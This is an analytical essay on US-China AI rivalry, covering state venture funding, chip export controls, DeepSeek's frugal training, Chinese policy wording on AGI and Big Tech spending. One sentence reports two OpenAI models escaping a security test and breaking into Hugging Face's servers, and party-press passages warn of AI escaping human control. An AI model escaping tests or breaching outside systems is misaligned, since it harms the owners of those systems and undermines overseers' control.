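Government funds chose AI companies with fewer existing products than private funds did, but those companies then increased their output faster. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that 71% of the AI companies with both kinds of funding got government money first. Private investors may have taken official backing as a sign that a company fitted government policy.

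This study has no outside source of variation like the weather, so it can't establish that government money caused the growth. A company that starts with few products also needs to add only a few more to record a high growth rate. SCCEI considers it unclear whether the extra innovation justifies the cost.

The findings give only limited support to the idea that state investors push China towards different technologies. Private funds put 21% of their money into AI, almost the same share as government funds, and four of the top five sectors were the same for both. The funds differed more in where they invested, with private funds clustered in rich coastal regions and government funds also active in poorer inland ones.

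Exports show more clearly how domestic demand can shape what a country sells. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and they bought more in years of domestic unrest. Chinese exports of other advanced technologies showed no such pattern, and neither did American exports of surveillance AI.

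Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a home-market effect, in which companies with many customers at home become good enough to compete abroad. They relied largely on deals that companies had announced, and American companies may not disclose sales to autocracies, but leaving the United States out of the comparison did not change the results.

### From police cameras to national programmes

Together, the police studies are good evidence that state demand raised output in one field of AI and that political motives did not reduce commercial innovation there. This supports the institutional explanation for the kind of technology a country builds, and counts against the view that autocracies can't sustain innovation because their rulers interfere too much.

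The studies are less clear about which institution matters. Police contracts signed in calm times also led to more commercial software, so the size of the orders and the data that came with them may matter more than repression. Beraja and colleagues see the same kind of process in American innovation funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in Israel's military-backed technology industry. An elected government could have a similar effect by buying AI for hospitals and giving suppliers access to medical records, although privacy law might limit the data.

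None of this evidence measures the effect of the race to AGI. The rivalry with the United States affected all the companies, and the method removes anything that affects them all equally. If the rivalry had doubled every company's output, the estimated percentage effect of a police contract could be the same. The comparisons are also between companies and prefectures within China, so they can't show how Chinese companies would have developed under American institutions.

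The contract records end in 2019, before large language models became important. Police video is valuable for recognising faces but much less so for chatbots, which need text, code and far more computing power. The researchers also count products, and acknowledge that most are small advances on existing technology. Two extra retail-camera systems are a commercial gain, but they are little evidence of who will build the most capable general model.

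### Chip controls since October 2022

Computing power is often the scarcest input for language models, and American rules have changed China's supply of it several times. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on calculation speed and a limit on the speed of their links to other chips. Developers need fast links because they train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its H100 but had slower links.

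In October 2023 the department closed this gap and blocked the H800 by dropping the test based on link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip with fast links and plenty of memory.

| Chip | Calculation speed (trillion operations a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | American rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 80 | Restricted since October 2022 |
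| H800 | 989 | 400 | 80 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 96 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 141 | Licences available since January 2026 |

The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials had started to discourage purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over possible security flaws in the chip.

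The H200, which calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20, followed a similar course. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to H200 sales after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, and that the US government began considering individual applications in January 2026. The government approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

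Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had stopped shipping them. Reuters noted that she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

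In the same week, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. They could do this because earlier rules mostly covered the shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

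This history doesn't fit a simple account of either government racing to AGI. If American officials believed that a short lead could decide the future, they would have little reason to hurry the sale of fast chips to their main rival, unless they thought that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware mattered more. Chinese leaders who believed the same would have reason to let in every chip available. Beijing's import limits make more sense as part of a long campaign for self-reliance, which is partly a response to American pressure.

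Beijing has helped to prolong the chip shortage since 2025, so how a Chinese laboratory copes without H200s in late 2026 no longer shows the effect of American controls alone. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems delayed the model and forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips for training.

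### Whether shortage explains frugal design

If the constraint explanation is right, Chinese developers will economise on whatever is scarce, and economise less as supply improves. The controls are a useful test because the US government chose the dates, but they are a weaker natural experiment than the police contracts. They affected all Chinese laboratories at once, so there is no similar group with unlimited chips to compare them with. Companies also stockpiled chips before new rules took effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days after the first rule, so a change in Chinese AI after October 2022 could be a response to either event.

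| Period | Best Nvidia chip legally on sale | What Chinese developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100, then the world's standard AI chip | Built low-cost computing clusters and very large models that used little computing power for their size, and released some models openly |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | Stockpiled chips; Alibaba released its first open-weight Qwen models |
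| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | DeepSeek released V3 and R1, having trained V3 on H800s |
| April to July 2025 | No H20 without a licence | Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot AI released large open-weight models |
| July to December 2025 | H20, discouraged by Beijing | DeepSeek reduced the cost of handling long texts |
| From January 2026 | H200 by licence, limited by Beijing | Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI continued to release large open-weight models |

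A laboratory may spend many months designing and training a model, so a model released after an export control may not have been influenced by it. Alibaba released Qwen3 about two weeks after the H20 restriction became public in April 2025, so the restriction can't have influenced its design.

The details of a design are better evidence of the controls' effect than its date. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, describes a final training run on 2,048 H800s that would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. The H800's particular weakness was the slow links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for communication, overlapped communication with calculation, and limited how many groups of chips had to work on each piece of text. Engineers with H100s would have gained less from this work, so the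 controls probably caused some of it.

The shortage explains other savings less well. DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, released in May 2024, used a method that greatly reduced the memory needed to keep track of a conversation. But the H800 had as much memory as the H100, so the export rules hadn't made memory unusually scarce. A cheaper model would have been valuable even without the rules, because Chinese customers pay less for software. V2's low prices started a price war among Chinese AI companies.

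Some frugal habits are also older than the controls. In 2021 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, using a cheaper version of the chip. Its engineers later reported that the cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard system and performed almost as well. Also in 2021, Alibaba researchers reported training a model with 10 trillion parameters on just 512 chips. They used a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. Google, which had no shortage of chips, had already used this method at a large scale, and DeepSeek later adopted it for V2 and V3.

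A shortage of chips seems to explain the size of Chinese training runs better than it explains their methods. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips rather than money. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged in its report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. This evidence supports the constraint explanation for a country's pace at the frontier, a subject the police studies don't address.

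Chinese developers might stay frugal even with a larger supply of chips. A method that halves the cost of training is still useful when chips are plentiful, because a laboratory can train a larger model for the same money. If DeepSeek kept its methods after the shortage ended, this would not prove that Chinese institutions had caused them. What laboratories did with the extra chips would be better evidence. The constraint explanation predicts much larger training runs, whereas institutions might lead laboratories to use the chips to serve factories and consumers.

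The H200 sales were too small to settle this. A company with 10,000 of the chips could repeat V3's final training run in about 12 days. But the most advanced models need far more computing power than V3, and large internet companies also need chips to serve their existing users. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be a much better test if Beijing let them into the mainland.

### Whether shortage explains open release

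A shortage of chips could also encourage a company to release its models openly. If it can't serve millions of users from its own data centres, it may let other companies run its models, and gain reputation and improvements in return.

The timing only weakly supports this. Researchers at Tsinghua University released the trained parameters of GLM-130B, a large language model, in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Alibaba began releasing its Qwen models in August 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy H800s.

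Companies facing the same shortage also made different choices. ByteDance kept its main models closed, while Alibaba released many models openly but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models through 2024, but in February 2025 the company announced that it would release its next main model openly. The announcement came less than a month after DeepSeek's R1 became famous and two months before the United States restricted H20 exports, so competition from DeepSeek explains the change better than a new shortage does. In the United States, Meta released its Llama models openly even though it had plenty of chips.

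In the 2024 interview, Liang described open release as a matter of culture and a way to attract talented people. Founders may give flattering reasons for commercial decisions, but this one is plausible because DeepSeek had a rich parent company and little need for immediate revenue. The chip shortage may have made open release more attractive to some Chinese companies, but it was neither necessary nor enough to cause it.

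### How much computing power got through

The legal supply of chips is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese developers had. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers probably brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction on the H20.

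Other companies moved model training abroad. The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, then used about 300 rented servers there to train a model on the data they had brought. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres.

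If Chinese laboratories had more computing power than the rules allowed, their shortage was milder than one would infer from the official dates. A comparison based on those dates would then tend to understate the effect of a severe shortage on design. Access also varied between companies. A large internet company could rent whole data centres abroad, while a small laboratory might have had only its old stockpile, so unequal access to chips may explain part of what looks like a difference in strategy.

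The November 2026 rule could be a cleaner test, because it targets rented computing power and may affect companies unequally. If shortage drives frugal design, the companies that relied most on foreign data centres should shrink their training runs, or find new ways to save computing power, sooner than those with enough chips at home.

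## What governments and laboratories say they are pursuing

Police contracts and chip controls help explain what Chinese companies can do, but the race explanation also depends on what leaders want. Governments and laboratories in both countries publish a lot about their aims. They usually write for a particular audience, such as local officials, investors or a foreign rival, so a stated aim may differ from the real one.

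| Date | Text | Stated aim | Place of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* | Make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | One research topic among many, under an ambiguous name |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session | Gain the advantage in AI and rely less on foreign technology | No explicit mention |
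| July 2025 | US *AI Action Plan* | Global dominance in AI | Not the stated goal |
| August 2025 | China's AI Plus plan | Smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | No mention |
| March 2026 | China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan | Breakthroughs in core technology and AI throughout the economy | Something to "explore" |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal | Manage the risks of advanced AI | Warning about an "intelligence explosion" |

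### From the 2017 plan to the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

China's 2017 AI plan set off American fears of losing an AI race to China, according to Transformer. Besides the goal for 2030, the State Council set targets for the core AI industry to reach 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. *News Analysis* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That would mean it passed the 2030 target five years early, although officials may now include more kinds of company.

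The 2017 plan contains the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, quotes the plan's passage on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that AGI was a core research target from the outset. But the passage is about a branch of theory. The analysis also says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, although the passage it quotes does.

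The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, first used the term 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, then explained that 通用人工智能 can do many tasks while specialised AI does one, and said it was at an early stage. The industry ministry next made it a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, according to ChinaTalk. One goal for the technology was to build data centres containing 1,024 chips. American companies have built clusters of around 100,000 chips.

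In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He called for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software under Chinese control. Jamestown considers this a tacit endorsement of AGI. But Xi could have said the same about any technology he thought important, and the official report's headline called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications.

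Three months later the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* opened by describing a race for dominance through wide use of American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which the United States could achieve without building AGI.

China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a goal of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" for 2035, alongside its targets for devices and agents. Transformer found no reference in the plan to AGI or superintelligence. Jamestown nevertheless calls the targets "AGI-linked", because the plan promotes agents and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). By that standard, almost any use of modern AI, including a phone with a built-in assistant, would count as pursuing AGI.

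The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan guides Chinese policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. The plan calls for very large computing clusters and more humanoid robots, and it encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence".

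The government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, infers that officials see AGI as a goal for later years and want the economic benefits of existing AI first. Ben Murphy points out that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects. A government running a crash programme to build AGI would probably want more control over the route.

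China's plan also describes rivalry. Chorzempa quotes its phrases about "fierce international competition" and winning the "strategic initiative", and finds them similar in spirit to the American plan. But this rivalry concerns AI and advanced technology in general, and the drafters didn't present AGI as something China must achieve first.

### Why the 2026 wording matters

A reader could reasonably take 通用人工智能 in the 2017 plan to mean general-purpose AI. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks this reading no longer works for the Five-Year Plan. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan has a separate term for general-purpose large models, 通用大模型, which the drafters could have used if they had meant versatile systems such as chatbots.

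The verb "explore" supports Qian's interpretation, since officials are unlikely to ask researchers to explore paths towards something that companies already sell. Costigan and Transformer still prefer the weaker translation, "general-purpose AI", and the plan has no definition that would settle the matter. Its drafters probably meant something well beyond current models, but not necessarily human-level AI.

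Other party publications now use the term in its stronger sense. People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (*Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence*, 2026) distinguishes 通用人工智能 from 超级人工智能, or superintelligence. In July, Zhong Yan's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (*Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, 2026), reported Elon Musk's warning that AI might escape human control once somebody achieves 通用人工智能, which would make little sense if the term meant "general-purpose AI". Because Zhong was paraphrasing an American, the passage shows how Chinese readers can understand the term but doesn't establish what the planners meant by it.

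Beijing's city government has also used the phrase about exploring paths. In May 2023 it announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, and it had already helped to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. The wording may therefore have moved from a city programme into national policy. The science and education ministries also backed the institute, so the central government was involved early on.

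### Warnings in the party press

Party publications printed different views of advanced AI in 2026. In January the AI scientist Zeng Yi warned in *People's Daily* against an arms race and said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right. In June a party magazine published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (*The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, 2026). Yang called AI a new "production tool" and blamed the panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology.

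Yang's essay also combines all three explanations for China's course. Yang lists state coordination and a complete industrial system among the country's strengths, and foreign control of advanced training chips as its main technical weakness. Yang argues that outside pressure can stimulate innovation and should push China away from the Western habit of accumulating computing power and electricity.

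In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong described loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach, but concluded that countries should keep developing AI while improving its governance. Also in July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governments must ensure AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

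In an article published on 16 November, *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs's summary. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk from such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The article's term, 智能爆发, is looser than the English "intelligence explosion", which translators more often render as 智能爆炸. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean an "intelligence burst". But the warning about survival doesn't depend on the term, and someone who expected AI to remain a better kind of factory software would have no reason to give that warning.

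The article is good evidence that some influential people in the party take far more powerful AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership has made a decision, since some readers regard it as the journal's own view. It also contains no call to slow down. Fear of losing control does not imply a wish to develop such AI first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that fear makes a state willing to pause.

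Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times in September (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). China had just dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering". The *Qiushi* article appeared two months later, so either official opinion changed quickly or opinions differ within the party.

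### The Trump–Xi meetings of September and November 2026

Xi visited Washington in September, and Trump met him again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both meetings dealt with AI, but most of the known agreements were reported in American statements.

| Subject | Reported agreement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | Any binding rules |
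| Emergencies | A channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Military use | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | How involved, and how anyone would check |
| Safety | "Joint guardrails" | What the guardrails are |
| Advanced chips | None | Export controls |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet that is the source for the September agreements. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, added that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". In November Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The next day Trump announced the joint guardrails. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the statement on military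 decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the new term and attached importance to it. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in official documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators had 60 days to define it.

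American documents are now ambiguous in much the same way as the Chinese term 通用人工智能. An official who writes about "super intelligence" may mean either a machine far beyond human ability or an ordinary chatbot. The change of name is therefore poor evidence that the US government has decided to build superintelligence.

None of the reported agreements limits how capable a model either country may train. The two governments could still be racing, just as the United States and the Soviet Union went on building nuclear weapons for decades after setting up a hotline in 1963.

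### Three readings of Chinese intentions

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They found that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that top leaders hadn't made it a national priority. They saw no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, Beijing wanted to use AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

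The Five-Year Plan only slightly weakens their point about priorities, because naming a topic to explore doesn't make it a target. The 2026 meetings strengthen their claim that China was open to cooperation on risks. They also expected government support for open models to last, which is less certain now. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would be one of the signs of a race, although a government might also impose them to prevent misuse.

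Jamestown, writing before the plan, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It called AGI a "top-priority project" and argued that Beijing pursues frontier research and diffusion together, with each supporting the other. The plan supports the claim that Beijing pursues both, and Jamestown was right that AGI was becoming an explicit subject of national policy. But if AGI were a top-priority project, it would probably appear in the annual work report. Jamestown also cites the ambitions of Alibaba's chief executive as evidence of what the party-state believes, even though private companies in China often have their own goals.

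Chinese laboratory leaders are much more explicit about AGI than their government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's Wu Yongming went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. His statement is an exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Other executives disagree. Baidu's Robin Li thought the best AI was far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to use AI on practical problems of development.

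Some talk about AGI is marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes the AGI Bar in Shanghai, which advertises that it is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone asking about China's AGI ambitions to specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by "China".

Qian's own view is that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will transform everything. Many Chinese scientists, in Qian's account, expect AGI to need a body and physical feedback. Zhang Peng, who runs the laboratory Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), has described how this might work:

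1. Developers build a model that understands language and images and can make judgements about the physical world.
2. They give it "hands and feet", so that it can act.
3. The model predicts what its actions will do, then carries them out.
4. It receives the results as a training signal and updates itself, and the loop starts again.

American laboratories mostly expect recursive self-improvement to come from AI that writes code. Improvement through physical interaction is slower, because robots take time to move and they break things. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of robotics research at Tsinghua University, places interaction with the physical world last, after AI has learned to deal with people and with virtual environments. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, thinks that physical experience is crucial but that large models will remain the foundation.

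Qian attributes the appeal of this theory partly to scarce computing power. If AGI depends on robots and real-world data, China's factories become an advantage and its shortage of chips matters less. The shortage may have made the theory more popular, but the idea is older, since Zhang Bo began working on embodied AI in the 1980s.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that leading state-funded institutes were also exploring embodied alternatives to large models as a way to AGI. The expert invited to the April 2025 Politburo session, Zheng Nanning, thinks AGI must perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Eleven months later, the Five-Year Plan mentioned embodied AI and AGI in the same sentence. The order of events fits Qian's claim that scientists influenced the plan, but officials also want robots because China's workforce is shrinking.

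Later events fit Qian's description of the government better than the other two. AGI has entered national policy, and *Qiushi* has warned about what might follow AGI, but the government's yearly goals are still about using AI. Events fit Qian's account of the laboratories less well. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. These views are close to the American theory. DeepSeek also never showed much interest in robots.

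ChinaTalk suggested in early 2025 that a real change would show in officials' tone and in the government or big investors starting to concentrate resources on AGI. The tone has changed, but resources have not clearly followed. Transformer, writing after the plan, found no concerted effort to centralise computing power. China is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that it is meant to send work to underused data centres.

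### How American companies and officials describe the race

American laboratories have made AGI central to their plans and expect it soon. In early 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a near-term thing", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who dislikes the term "AGI", predicted something equivalent within one or two years. Altman aims to have AI build its own successor in 2028.

Many also present AGI as a contest with China. Amodei warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and proposed that allied democracies restrict rivals' access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He feared that China would become competitive once its leaders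 recognised the importance of AGI, but didn't claim that China was already racing, so evidence that its leaders hadn't yet done so doesn't refute his argument.

The US government's position has shifted more than the companies' positions. Senior Biden officials told Axios that their decisions on AI aimed to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch", and some expected AGI to arrive soon. Under Trump, the race continued but its goal changed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI has advanced so quickly since then that his claim now looks doubtful. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump was using the term "super intelligence" while calling fears about AI exaggerated.

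The American government doesn't fit the race explanation perfectly either. It has treated AI as a race under two presidents, but under Trump it has mostly described the prize as markets and dominance. Among American institutions, private laboratories most clearly state AGI as their aim.

### Did American institutions create the race story?

Transformer describes how companies and their allies used competition with China to win arguments in Washington. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Other advocates used the rivalry for different purposes.

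| Advocate | Policy the advocate wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, to the US Senate in 2018 | Lighter rules on technologies such as facial recognition |
| A national AI commission chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
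| OpenAI, in comments on the *AI Action Plan* | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | Fewer restrictions on chip exports |

Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to competition with China, but Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Belief in a race therefore makes policies easier to promote, but doesn't determine which policies people favour.

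American institutions gave these advocates unusually good access. People moved between think tanks, companies and the White House. Several officials behind the 2022 chip controls had worked together at a Georgetown research centre, and Trump recruited advisers from Silicon Valley's investors and AI firms. Companies can also fund political campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a group that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI development. Chinese companies lobby too, but they can't finance rival candidates for a national legislature.

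This evidence shows that firms promoted the story and sometimes stood to gain from it, but not how much policy would have differed if they hadn't. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while two of its contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, were pressing for more, but generals may have wanted the technology anyway. The story also started from something real, China's 2017 plan. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent support for his view of China. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

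The belief that AGI is close can serve its promoters and still be correct. Somebody who holds it has good reason to join an AI company, invest in chips or seek a job in government, so the belief may come before the financial interest. But where officials got the belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If ten officials all learned about AGI from the same few companies and think tanks, their agreement is little better evidence than one official's opinion.

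The story also combines several claims that may not be equally true. Rapid progress in 2026 has strengthened the claim that AGI could come soon. Chinese texts give little support to the claim that Beijing is already racing towards it. Whether the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest depends on how AI develops, and neither lobbying records nor Chinese plans can settle that question.

Institutions also affect what people in China say about AGI. State-backed laboratories describe AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, and academics at leading universities write reports on how AGI would help manufacturing or public administration. Scientists who want funding from Beijing have a reason to emphasise such practical uses, so statements from China may understate interest in AGI. Statements from the United States may exaggerate the race, because executives who want help from Washington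 have a reason to mention China.

### What documents can establish

The written record is most reliable for tracking what has changed. Chinese planners mentioned AI far more often in 2026 than in 2021 and added AGI to national policy. The American government moved from worrying about AGI to promoting American technology, and then renamed AI. These changes don't establish either government's motives. Xi could use the same sentence about wanting the advantage in AI whether he fears the United States, wants faster growth or needs the military to modernise.

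A government's silence about AGI is even weaker evidence of its aims. A government with a secret AGI project would have good reason to leave its public plans unchanged, though it would find it harder to hide the chips and electricity the project used.

Meeting a plan's target also doesn't show that the plan caused the result. China's AI industry passed its 2030 target early, but ChatGPT appeared halfway through the plan period, and demand for AI then surged in countries that had set no such target.

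## Who pays for AI and who directs it

Spending is usually better evidence of priorities than a published plan, because money spent on one thing isn't available for another. In the United States, a few large companies pay for most of the computing power behind AI. Chinese companies also pay for much of China's, but a national fund, state banks and many local governments contribute too. In both countries, the people who supply the money make only some of the decisions.

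### American companies and their lenders

In January 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were on course for about $650 billion of capital spending that year, mainly on data centres and chips. By October the expected total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Not all of this is for AI, since the total also includes spending on Amazon's warehouses.

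Profits no longer cover these costs comfortably. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. In the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in.

Technology companies have therefore turned to lenders. They borrowed around $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027. Even Meta has had to offer lenders more than 7% a year. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle have also committed to over $3 trillion of future spending, including some 30-year leases.

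To see what returns this requires, suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 7%. It spends 65% on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, the same split as Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter. Google expects the equipment to last six years, and we assume the buildings last 20.

- The equipment loses $10.8 billion of its value each year.
- The buildings lose about $1.8 billion.
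- Interest costs $7 billion in the first year.

The new data centres have to earn nearly $20 billion a year before the company pays for electricity or staff. If the four companies had financed all their 2026 spending on these terms, they would need to earn about $143 billion a year. All four expect to spend more in 2027.

Few specialised products could earn that much, while a company can sell one general model to programmers, lawyers and schools. As the theory of directed technical change predicts, this larger market gives investors good reason to prefer very large general models. But cloud companies can also earn money by renting servers to thousands of customers who run small models, so these investors have a more direct interest in computing power than in AGI.

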